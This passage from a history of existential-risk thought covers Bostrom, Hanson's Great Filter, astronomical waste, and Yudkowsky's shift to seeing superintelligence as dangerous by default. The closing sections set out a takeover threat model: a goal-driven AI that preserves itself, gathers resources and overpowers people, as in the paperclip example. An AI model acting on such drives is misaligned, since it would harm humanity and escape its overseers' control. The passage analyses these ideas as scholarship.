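Bostrom did describe some indirect evidence. One piece was Hanson's argument that, since no alien civilisations are visible, some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely improbable. If that step lies ahead of humanity, the outlook is bad. Bostrom thought it could easily lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, and concluded that the argument gave only subtle hints. He said it would be bad news if astronomers found traces of life that had evolved independently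 on another planet, because the argument would then be stronger evidence of danger ahead.

Bostrom's own simulation argument was more pessimistic. Under it, people who don't think they live in a simulation must accept either that humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman, or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains anyone who runs large numbers of simulations of its ancestors. Humanity could survive under the second possibility, so the argument doesn't yield a figure like 25 per cent either. That figure seems to rest mostly on his judgement of the separate dangers, among which he ranked nanotechnology highest.

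Bostrom thought the exact figure mattered little, since even a 1 per cent chance would deserve very serious attention when so much was at stake. From this he derived a rule of thumb he called Maxipok, which is to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He and others later tried to count the future lives at stake.

Maxipok differs from the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action removes all risk of extinction, so the worst case is always extinction, and that rule would have people enjoy themselves as if extinction were certain. Maxipok also differs from weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, as Yudkowsky had recommended. If one policy has a 90 per cent chance of a tolerable future and another has an 89 per cent chance of a magnificent one, maxipok favours the first, because it counts every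 okay outcome as equally good. Bostrom did not claim that maxipok was always right, and acknowledged other moral aims.

Some of Bostrom's practical advice was uncontroversial. He wanted more research on existential risks, observing that scholars had written more about the dung fly, and more money for tracking asteroids and controlling epidemics. He also wanted a public watchdog for risky physics experiments, because the scientists who judged their safety often had a stake in carrying them out.

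Bostrom's main proposal, which he called differential technological development, was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Vaccines should come before engineered diseases, and defences against replicators should come before many countries can build replicators. He doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban that is sometimes broken might be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned product copies itself.

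Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first replicators and the first good defence against them. Having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless it helped people reach superintelligence by uploading human minds. And humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway.

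This is close to Yudkowsky's argument for haste, although Bostrom no longer assumed that the superintelligence would be good. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology causes a disaster and *s* the chance that superintelligence does. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*). If superintelligence comes first and turns out well, it reduces *n* to *m*, and the chance of surviving both becomes (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*), which is higher.

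But the comparison treats *s* as fixed, and hurrying might increase it. Suppose, for illustration, that *n* and *s* are both 20 per cent and that a superintelligence would cut *n* to 5 per cent. Hurrying is then worthwhile if it raises *s* to no more than about 33 per cent. If *n* is only 1 per cent, hurrying is a mistake if it raises *s* above 20.8 per cent, even if the superintelligence would remove the nanotechnology risk altogether. So the advice depends on nanotechnology being both very dangerous and fairly close.

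### Whether this answers Joy

Bostrom and Joy agreed that a destructive replicator would be easier to build than a defence against it. Joy concluded that nobody should develop the technology, while Bostrom argued for delaying it until the defence was ready. A delay of some years is easier to maintain than a permanent ban, and it still lets people eventually have the technology's benefits, including the medical ones that Joy also valued.

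It still needs enforcement, as Bostrom's example of a leading laboratory that has just built an assembler shows. Plans for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, most of the research has been published, and other laboratories will soon catch up. Bostrom wanted the responsible countries to restrict the use of assemblers and monitor everyone thoroughly until defences existed. They would first try to persuade any country that refused to join, and then threaten or use force, even if it had attacked nobody. He thought that developing the technology without adequate regulation would amount to aggression, and would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

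That is temporary relinquishment backed by military force. If one breach can defeat a ban, it can also defeat a delay. Bostrom also did not reply to Joy's worry that the shield might attack the biosphere, although his plan depends on someone building one.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), two researchers in the field that grew out of Bostrom's paper, made a similar complaint in *Democratising Risk*. They saw no reason why speeding up some technologies and slowing down others worldwide should be more feasible than banning a few. Adjusting the pace of technologies this way also requires people to know years in advance which inventions will be dangerous. As evidence that restraint is possible, they described weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. Governments agreed to a treaty against its military use in 1976, and research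 on weather modification seems to have declined.

The example is evidence against the idea that states always build whatever weapons they can. It is weaker evidence about replicators, because secret rainmaking by one country would not end the world, and Bostrom had already allowed that imperfect bans can work for technologies of that kind. His claim that a ban on replicators would probably leak is better supported than his implication that his alternative would not.

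### Transhumanist values in the definition

Some of the disagreement with Joy comes from Bostrom's definition. One of his crunches is "technological arrest", in which humanity never becomes posthuman because the transition proves too difficult. He wrote that without technology the chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil, and explained that this followed from his definition. A world that permanently gave up the technologies it needed to become posthuman would therefore have suffered an existential disaster, however well people lived. Joy, who doubted that near-immortality was the best utopia to aim for, had no reason to accept this.

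Cremer and Kemp made this their central objection. They imagined people living sustainably and equally for a billion years without much new technology, and pointed out that Bostrom's scheme puts this future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Few people who aren't transhumanists would do so. Bostrom didn't say that the two outcomes were equally bad, and putting them in one category doesn't imply that they are. But under Maxipok all that matters is whether an outcome is okay, so there is no reason to prefer a coin toss that could end in a billion peaceful years to one that could end in extinction.

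Bostrom's classes depended on values, and he wrote that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. In his example, if a desirable future has to include most of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later is an existential disaster, because almost all of them will have died. On that view, the 150,000 deaths a day that troubled Yudkowsky are part of a disaster already under way. Bostrom left open whether a desirable future has to include these people, although the answer would determine whether Maxipok recommends caution or speed.

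Limiting the definition to extinction, the obvious remedy, would make it too narrow, as the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explained in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Her examples were a nuclear war that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, and a totalitarian government that uses advanced technology to rule the whole world forever. Neither kills everyone, but one need not be a transhumanist to think them nearly as bad as extinction. Even extinction needs qualifying, since nobody would mourn if *Homo sapiens* gradually evolved into another species that was just as intelligent and capable of happiness.

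Greaves preferred to define an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Yudkowsky's *Plan* used the same probability-weighted total to compare actions. Her definition also settles how to interpret Bostrom's "permanently". If a world dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of falling, the best possible future is still possible, so in one sense humanity has lost no potential, but the expected value of its future has fallen sharply.

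The definition also leaves readers to supply their own values. Someone who thinks a billion years of simple life would be splendid can use it without counting that future as a catastrophe. Other philosophers had suggested to Greaves that a value-free definition might be easier to use in scientific discussions, or among people whose values differ, but she was not convinced that either reason favoured such a definition. Cremer and Kemp were wary of abstract definitions, which can hide their authors' values, and credited Bostrom with stating his openly. They suggested that researchers study the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

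The general idea still holds despite the objection, but Bostrom's classes need to change, because his definition of a crunch assumes that becoming posthuman is the goal. That assumption matters a lot for policy, since it rules out in advance the option of permanently stopping technological development. It matters less for his list of dangers, because he thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and a bang is bad on almost anyone's values.

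### Leslie and Rees

Others were similarly alarmed without hoping for posthumans. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996, and Bostrom drew on it throughout his paper. Joy cited Leslie's estimate that the risk of extinction was at least 30 per cent, which Leslie gave for the next five centuries.

Leslie also defended the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had devised. Beard and Torres (2024) give a numerical example in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field. Up to 100 billion people have lived so far. The example assumes that the total will eventually be either 200 billion or 100 trillion, and that you should think of yourself as a random sample from all of them. Your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two if the total is small, but one in a thousand if it is large. Living this early therefore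 favours the small total by 500 to 1. Someone who had given the small total a 1 per cent chance should now give it about 83 per cent.

The argument only revises estimates that people already have. According to Joy, Leslie's estimate of 30 per cent did not include it. Bostrom thought the reasoning might be sound in theory but that the real world did not meet its conditions. Most of the dispute is about who belongs in the group from which you are a random sample, a question nobody has settled.

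Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. He covered many of the same dangers, including biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI and physics experiments, and gave civilisation about a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres place him in a tradition, going back to the physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons after 1945, of scientists who warned the public about the risks of research. Joy looked to the same tradition and proposed that the American Academy take up his concerns as part of its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957.

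These estimates measure different things, although they appear to agree. Leslie's was for extinction within five hundred years, Rees's for the collapse of civilisation within a hundred, and Bostrom's for any existential disaster at any time. They were also not fully independent, since Bostrom had learned from Leslie and the writers were considering much the same list of technologies. Beard and Torres think Rees's figure has little scientific value, though they credit it with drawing attention to the subject. Leslie and Rees do show that a person could take the danger of extinction as seriously as Bostrom did without wanting anyone to become posthuman.

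## The argument from the size of the future, 2002 to 2008

Anyone who wants people to go on living has a reason to fear extinction, but Bostrom and several of his colleagues thought the size of the possible future was a much bigger reason. The rest of the universe seems to be unused. If humanity survives the next century or so, its descendants might fill a large part of it, and otherwise perhaps nobody will.

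### Why this century

In *The Future of Humanity*, which had circulated as a draft since 2007, Bostrom (2009) sorted the possible long-term futures into four kinds. Humanity may die out. Civilisation may collapse and recover in an endless cycle. Technology may level off not far above its present level. Or people may reach a posthuman condition, which in this paper means any radical change in how people live, such as an enormous increase in lifespan or population, with or without changes to human biology.

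The paper relies on Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, the idea that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that possible technology could give them. Funding decisions would then change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually arrive. The conjecture would be false if some invention were physically possible but too hard for anyone ever to make.

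Bostrom argued that the two middle futures, repeated collapse and a plateau, are unlikely to last. Endlessly repeated collapse needs a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never enough to kill everyone. If each cycle has even a 1 per cent chance of ending in extinction or a breakthrough, the pattern has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500 cycles. A plateau needs somebody to stop research in every country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance or mind control required might amount to a posthuman condition. Bostrom allowed that a very stable political system could hold a plateau for longer than the cycles would last, but the longer the period, the more likely humanity is to have died out or become posthuman.

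That is a reasonable argument about the very long run, but the focus on this century comes from a separate claim, which Bostrom put cautiously, that this century or the next few may be a critical phase. Humanity has survived volcanoes and asteroids for tens of thousands of years, so he expected the greatest risks to come from new technology. After the critical phase, the risk might fall a long way. A superintelligence could foresee dangers and plan for them, a single disaster would be unlikely to reach colonies in several solar systems, and any invention bound to destroy humanity would already have done so.

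On this scale, even climate change looked small. Bostrom cited the Stern Review, a report for the British government, which estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as permanently losing 5 to 20 per cent of consumption per person. By comparison, world output per person had grown by about 860 per cent during the twentieth century.

### Counting the lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost while the energy of the stars goes unused. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way, because the larger the region, the less certain it is that other civilisations would have left its resources alone. He took the supercluster to contain ten trillion (10¹³) stars.

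His lower estimate assumes ten billion biological humans around an average star. His higher estimate assumes minds running on computers instead. A planet-sized structure built with molecular nanotechnology might use a star's energy to perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ at most, so one star could run 10²⁵ minds. If a life lasts about a century, then a century of delay loses as many lives as there would be people alive at any one time.

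| | Biological people | Minds in computers |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Lives per star at one time | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

Bostrom rounded the last figure up to 10²⁹. His number for the computing power of a star came from an unpublished manuscript, and nobody has built the nanotechnology it assumes. But he said only the hugeness of the numbers mattered, and he was right that they stay huge even with large errors. If the estimate of computing power is a million times too high, a century of delay still means 10³² fewer lives.

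The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković had published a far higher figure in 2002, in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*. He started from the light of the supercluster's stars, which together shine about 10¹² times as brightly as the Sun. Computers running at 2.73 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, could in theory use a century of that light to process about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits of information. Ćirković assumed that they would manage a tenth of this and divided by 10²³ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of a human being, to get 5 × 10⁴⁶ lifetimes lost per century.

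The last step looks like a mistake. Dyson derived his 10²³ from the heat a human body gives off in about one second, which he took as the length of a single moment of awareness, so dividing by it gives seconds of human life. A 70-year life lasts about 2.2 billion seconds, so the corrected figure is roughly 2 × 10³⁷ lives, about a quarter of Bostrom's. Bostrom quoted the uncorrected estimate but set it aside because no known technology comes close to capturing all that energy.

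Ćirković concluded that people should hurry to colonise space. In his story, a civilisation thinks it has forever, then discovers that the expansion of its universe is speeding up, as astronomers had recently found ours is. Distant regions will pass permanently out of reach, so the inhabitants give up their leisurely habits and spend their money on space travel. Ćirković warned that too conservative an approach to colonisation might lose a substantial fraction of all the experience humanity could have had. His numbers don't support this, because a century's delay is only one ten-millionth of a billion years, and the stars will last for many billions.

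### Safety before speed

The first two sections of *Astronomical Waste* seem to favour colonising space as quickly as possible, because colonising the supercluster one second sooner would create 10²⁹ extra lives, a benefit no ordinary charity can match. Bostrom then points out that these lives would also be lost if colonisation never happened.

Suppose the stars will be usable for *T* more years and the chance that humanity eventually reaches them is *p*. The expected value of the future is then proportional to *pT*. If a delay of *D* years would raise the chance by one percentage point, the value becomes proportional to (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *D*). The two values are equal when *D* = 0.01*T*/(*p* + 0.01). Since *p* + 0.01 is a probability and can't be more than 1, this *D* is at least a hundredth of *T*. If *T* is a billion years, a low figure for the life of a galaxy, reducing the risk by one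 percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years.

Equivalently, a delay of one year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in a billion. When the calculation counted only the people alive in 2000, a year's delay had to lower the risk by nearly one percentage point to make up for the deaths in the meantime. So even if Yudkowsky, who argued for haste, and Bostrom, who argued for caution, agreed about every fact, the reduction in risk they required to justify a delay could differ by a factor of millions, because they counted different people.

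Bostrom concluded that the utilitarian's instruction to maximise wellbeing reduces in practice to "Minimize existential risk!" According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, he coined the phrase in his title, "astronomical waste", for the value lost through delay, but later writers mostly use it for the value that would be lost through extinction.

The algebra assumes that a civilisation that survives the present danger will then last about as long as its stars. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised that assumption in a series of papers since 2023. If every century instead carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and each century humanity survives is worth *v*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise it to *v*/*r*, a gain of exactly *v*, or one century's worth, whatever the value of *r*. Someone who thinks the risk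 is high and will stay high therefore has only an ordinary reason to make this century safer.

Bostrom's idea of a critical phase, after which centuries become much safer, is meant to answer this objection. But a civilisation will last a billion years on average only if its risk of extinction falls to about one in ten million per century. Spreading between stars is a reason to expect some fall, but hardly one that large. The objection also has limits, since a century in a colonised galaxy would contain far more lives than a century on Earth, so *v* would grow. And even a 1 per cent chance that the risk falls that far makes the expected future 100,000 centuries long.

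But the argument then relies on a small chance of an enormous payoff, which many people distrust for good reason. A billion years at 10³⁸ lives per century comes to 10⁴⁵ lives, so an action with one chance in 10³⁰ of preventing extinction is worth 10¹⁵ lives, over 100,000 times the present population. Nobody can estimate chances that small, and a theory that lets them outweigh famine relief seems to have gone wrong somewhere, though it is hard to say where. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any rule that always refuses such gambles must either give up vast possible gains to avoid tiny increases in risk, or rank some options in a circle.

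A more practical problem is that the huge numbers also multiply the harm done by mistakes. In 2000 Yudkowsky was sure that building a superintelligence quickly would lower the risk of extinction, and he later became sure of the opposite. If people can't tell which actions make extinction less likely, knowing that 10⁴⁵ lives are at stake won't help them choose.

### Whose lives count

*Astronomical Waste* is addressed mainly to total utilitarians, who think the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, but Bostrom argued that many others should accept its conclusion. The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, and that the value of each doesn't depend on how many others there are or how late it comes. It applies whether a good life consists of pleasure, friendship, or noble character and the appreciation of art.

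The argument doesn't depend on minds in computers. Someone who believes that a simulated person feels nothing can ignore the right-hand column of the table and still find over ten trillion potential lives lost with every second of delay. Whether a larger population makes the future better is a more serious point of disagreement. Someone who judges the future by its average quality of life would see no benefit in adding a trillion people who are as happy as the rest.

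Discounting the future also weakens Bostrom's conclusion more than he suggested when he said it could hold under some discounting. On his most optimistic estimate from 2002, a 75 per cent chance of avoiding existential disaster, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth a delay of 13 million years if the future is not discounted. If the value of a life falls by 1 per cent for every year it lies in the future, the same increase is worth a delay of only 16 months. The figure exceeds a century only when the rate is as low as a hundredth of 1 per cent. Few philosophers accept this sort of discounting, because at 1 per cent a year a death a thousand years from now matters about a twenty-thousandth as much as one today. Economists routinely use such rates, though often for other reasons, such as the expectation that later generations will be richer.

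The most common objection is that nobody is harmed by never being born. On a person-affecting view, people have duties to those who exist or will exist anyway, but no duty to create more happy people. In a section on this view, Bostrom argued that if nobody now alive will live to see the stars colonised, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That would be a disaster on the same scale as world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else.

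He then argued that people already alive might benefit, since Vinge's singularity or a cure for ageing might come within their lifetimes. Given how badly people forecast technology, he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1 per cent. If living for billions of years would be millions of times better than living for decades, even a 1 per cent chance makes the stakes for existing people astronomical. But speed matters to them because they have to stay alive until the technology arrives. A total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, whereas someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the near certainty of dying of old age.

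More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) calculated that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compared humanity to a patient with heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he assumed, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a risk *x* of killing everyone immediately, people gain life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the original 40, the risk must be below one third.

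The 97 per cent figure depends on counting a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years as slightly better than a certain 40 years, a gamble that very few people would take. Bostrom's more elaborate models give extra years less weight and allow time for safety research. Under these models, the best choice is often to delay for a few years, preferably once the technology is nearly ready. In some cases where the initial risk is very high, the best delay is much longer.

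The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But in a preface to the online version, Bostrom warns that the paper omits the analysis from the side of existential risk, and that he might never write one. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but thought it might be one part of a more plausible view. The new paper develops a different half of the argument from the old one but does not contradict it, since the old paper had already said that this stance favours speed.

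### The empty sky

If other civilisations already occupied most of the universe, human extinction would waste much less of it. A sympathetic reader raised this point in June 2007 on a stock market speculator's blog. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, agreed that philanthropy should go mainly to preventing extinction, and suspected that people who hadn't thought carefully about the Fermi paradox would overestimate how much of the universe is occupied. No one has seen any sign that other civilisations occupy any of it, which helps the argument but needs an explanation, and one possible explanation is alarming.

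Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, set out in full the argument that Bostrom had borrowed in 2002. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads through space:

1. a suitable star system
2. a molecule that copies itself
3. simple cells
4. complex cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. an explosion of colonisation

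Nothing among the billion trillion stars in view appears to have completed every step on the list, and Hanson called whatever prevents it the Great Filter. Biologists had plausible accounts of how the early steps could happen easily, and technological optimists had plausible accounts of how the last step could too. Hanson argued that these accounts can't all be right, so evidence that the early steps were easy makes humanity's future look worse.

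Bostrom (2008) presented the argument to a general audience in *Where Are They?*, and The Wilson Quarterly (2008) summarised it that summer. Bostrom wrote that he hoped probes would find Mars sterile. Microbes there would suggest that life starts easily, which would rule out one place in the past where the filter might be. A vertebrate fossil would rule out nearly all such places, and he said it would be the worst news ever printed on a newspaper's front page.

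Bostrom rejected the reply that aliens may prefer to stay at home. A single civilisation that sent out self-copying probes at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, so the reply works only if every civilisation abstains permanently. The same reasoning limits what a future filter could be. Asteroids and volcanoes would miss some civilisations, and one that collapsed a thousand times could still recover and arrive hundreds of millions of years ahead of humanity. The best candidate is a technology that almost every civilisation discovers and that destroys almost all of them.

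Bostrom lists badly designed superintelligence among the dangers in that article, but it doesn't fit this description well, because a machine that killed its makers would probably still be visible from afar. The silence is therefore more of a reason to worry about weapons than about the danger that came to preoccupy the Singularitarians.

There is some evidence that the filter lies in the past. Bostrom looked for steps that happened only once and took a very long time, such as the evolution of complex cells from simple ones, which took about 1.8 billion years. Hanson had shown that such waiting times can mislead. He imagined someone with one hour to open five locks by trial and error, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last two take about a quarter of an hour each on average, although one is ten times harder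 than the other. The gaps between major steps in the fossil record are roughly equal, as they would be if several of the steps were hard. But the gaps would be about the same whether a hard step had one chance in a thousand or one in a trillion, and a filter needs a step of the second kind.

Philosophers also disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Bostrom held that observers will always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that is common or rare, so its evolution on Earth is not evidence of how easily it evolves. A LessWrong post, *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead*, uses a different rule, which weights hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain. Its simplified example has three equally likely places for the filter. Two leave one civilisation at humanity's stage, and the third, where the filter comes after that stage, leaves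 three. Under this rule, the chance that the filter lies ahead rises from one in three to three in five. With a realistic number of planets, a future filter becomes almost certain.

Hanson hoped that a warning would help. If people had reason to think the filter was ahead, they might protect ecosystems even if that slowed growth, take more care over physics experiments, and build sealed refuges. Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum's *Great Filter*, objected that other civilisations could have looked at an empty sky and reached the same conclusion. If the filter is ahead, they failed anyway, so a precaution that would occur to most intelligent species probably doesn't work.

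### What would fill the universe

These arguments rest on the number of future lives or civilisations and leave open what the inhabitants would be like. Bostrom tried to describe them in "Letter from Utopia", a 2008 essay written as a letter to a present-day human from the posthuman they might become. The posthuman describes a happiness for which the human has no words, and asks them to conquer death, enlarge the mind and raise the quality of experience so that it can exist. The letter appeals to the reader's own prospects, so it is closer to Bostrom's discussion of existing people than to the argument about 10³⁸ potential lives.

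In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divided the history of the universe into six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, and technology. In the fifth, human technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth "The Universe Wakes Up". In an interview with Big Think, he described the epochs as stages in the evolution of information and said that people would use nanotechnology to put artificial intelligence into their bodies and brains, and then go out into the rest of the universe. In the book's epilogue, he estimated that a universe saturated with intelligence could perform about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, some 10⁶⁰ times the capacity of all human brains at the time. He also thought humanity was probably alone in the universe.

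Unlike Bostrom's total, Kurzweil's counts calculations, which are valuable only if they belong to lives worth living or are useful to someone who has such a life. The solar-system-sized calculator in Bostrom's 2002 paper would be a large step towards 10⁹⁰ even if it benefited no one. Kurzweil could reply that his sixth epoch grows out of people who have merged with their machines, and would keep what they care about. The value of the sixth epoch would then depend on how that merger, the fifth epoch, goes.

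Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did not think humans needed to be part of the future. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, who would inherit the future as children normally do. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, told other Extropians that Moravec expected the machines to settle in space and leave the Earth alone, at least for a while. If the robots are humanity's children, the end of the human species is a kind of succession. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also allowed for this. But whether people should welcome such successors depends on what the robots are like, and their makers could get that badly wrong.

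Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher then building an "artificial brain" at Xiamen University in China, expected people to fight over such machines. He had called them "artilects", short for artificial intellects, since *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990). In his 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War*, he estimated that a brain processes 10¹⁶ bits per second and that an asteroid-sized computer storing one bit on each atom could process 10⁵². He predicted that humanity would split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, Terrans, who want to stop them, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves.

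Cosmists see building artilects as a scientist's religion and human concerns as petty beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars. They don't want humanity to die out, but they accept the risk that the artilects will come to regard people as pests and exterminate them. Terrans think this is supremely selfish, because it risks everyone's life. They conclude that killing a few million Cosmists is better than losing billions of people, and that they must strike before the machines become too clever for them to stop. The Cosmists know these arguments and are prepared for the attack. De Garis expected the war late in this century, with billions of deaths, an estimate he extrapolated from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars.

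Three wars are too few to predict a fourth, and de Garis noted that supercomputers were close to the brain's processing rate without being intelligent. His account of the Terrans' motives is more interesting, because it uses the same kind of arithmetic as Bostrom. If the survival of the species outweighs everything else, it can seem to outweigh the lives of anyone who endangers it. In 2002 Bostrom had accepted the use of force against a country that refused to control nanotechnology.

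De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. Each side got between 40 and 60 per cent of the vote. He noticed that most people were torn, and said he was too.

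## Why superintelligence was expected to be dangerous by default, 2001 to 2008

De Garis feared that artilects might come to regard people as pests. Between 2001 and 2008, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the argument that a sufficiently capable machine would destroy humanity even if it had no opinion of people. It would do so as a side effect of pursuing almost any goal, unless its makers had chosen and specified that goal with great care. Yudkowsky did the most to spread this argument, although he had spent his teens arguing roughly the opposite.

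### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of blog posts Yudkowsky wrote in September 2008, reconstructs an argument from 1997 that building a superintelligence had to be right. According to the argument, if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility doesn't affect any calculation and people can act as if life has meaning. Philosophers have looked for that meaning for 2,500 years without success, so finding it is a job for a superintelligence. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence would exterminate humanity must think either that extermination is right, or that nothing is right or wrong, in which case building the machine can't be wrong either.

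The argument leaves out the possibility that there is a right thing to do but the machine doesn't do it. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind that understood what makes an action right would be compelled to take it.

Bostrom had questioned this assumption in an email that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted. He agreed that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but thought that whether it would act on that knowledge was a separate question. He wanted programmers to build in strong moral drives and a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer", because programmers can't foresee everything that follows from a value they write down. An AI that valued human survival but defined "human" too rigidly might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. Yudkowsky preferred an AI that looked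 for the correct answers itself.

He never gave up his objection to Bostrom, which was a good one and later became part of his own case that AI is dangerous. But he abandoned his belief that a machine left to itself would find the correct answers and follow them.

Yudkowsky slowly abandoned the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. He recalls that in 2001 he thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". This let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent, without doing much differently. He still planned to start programming as soon as the Singularity Institute had the money, even though this strategy had rested on the assumption he was giving up.

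In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky traces the final break with his earlier view to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced a particular outcome with no mind behind it. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and this third example helped him see that all three squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. People who picture an AI as a person with desires can easily imagine it growing wiser and wanting something better, but nobody expects that of a physical effect that simply makes one outcome happen. In Yudkowsky's new view, an AI has a model that predicts the results of its actions and a function that ranks those results. Its makers could put in any ranking, and the machine would steer towards the highest-ranked result.

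He then saw that his 1997 design, so far as it was coherent enough to do anything, would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. It had no final goal, because it was supposed to discover one.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky writes that in late 2002 he knew he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet", which loses a researcher a lot of status in a field that respects people who are ready to write code. He compares his earlier self to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt. He had accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone, but had never really believed that a Singularity could go wrong. He had argued for haste by comparing AI projects with their rivals and with nanotechnology. He now thought the problem had a fixed difficulty, so even the best project in the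 world could fall short and kill everyone.

Yudkowsky wrote all this six years later. He admits that he can't bear to reread his old work and isn't sure in what order things happened, and one reader who remembered the period thought that most of the change had come about a year earlier. *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, makes the change sound later and more abrupt. It plays recordings of Yudkowsky urging audiences to build AI, then jumps to the present and describes him as suddenly realising his mistake. But one of those talks, *The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion*, dates from 2006, four years after the change he describes. By then he no longer thought that any superintelligence would do, but he still wanted to build a Friendly one.

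### The argument in four steps

The argument that replaced his old view is spread over several works by different people. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Possible minds vary enormously, and human minds occupy a tiny part of the range.
2. A goal does not become humane because the mind that has it is clever.
3. For most goals, a mind does better if it survives, keeps its goal and acquires more resources.
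4. A mind far more capable than people will get its way, even if they try to stop it.

People are made of useful matter and live on a planet full of it. If all four steps are true, a superintelligence will probably destroy them unless its goal gives it a reason not to.

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave the standard example. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence and gives it the top goal of making paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom had used park benches in 1998 and a giant calculator in 2002, but paperclips caught on, perhaps because nobody could think that a machine making them had discovered a higher wisdom. The machine isn't angry or rebellious. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that such an AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it could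 use for something else.

### How far minds can differ

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky complained that stories about AI are really stories about people. Writers imagine machines as rebellious slaves, treacherous allies, or comrades whose affection might fail. Natural selection gave humans selfishness and a desire for revenge because these traits helped their ancestors reproduce. A program didn't evolve this way, so it needn't resent its makers, however they treat it.

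This is reassuring about robot revolts, but kindness, pity and a sense of fairness evolved in the same way, so a program would lack those by default too. Yudkowsky made the point again in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. He described old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had assumed that a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive.

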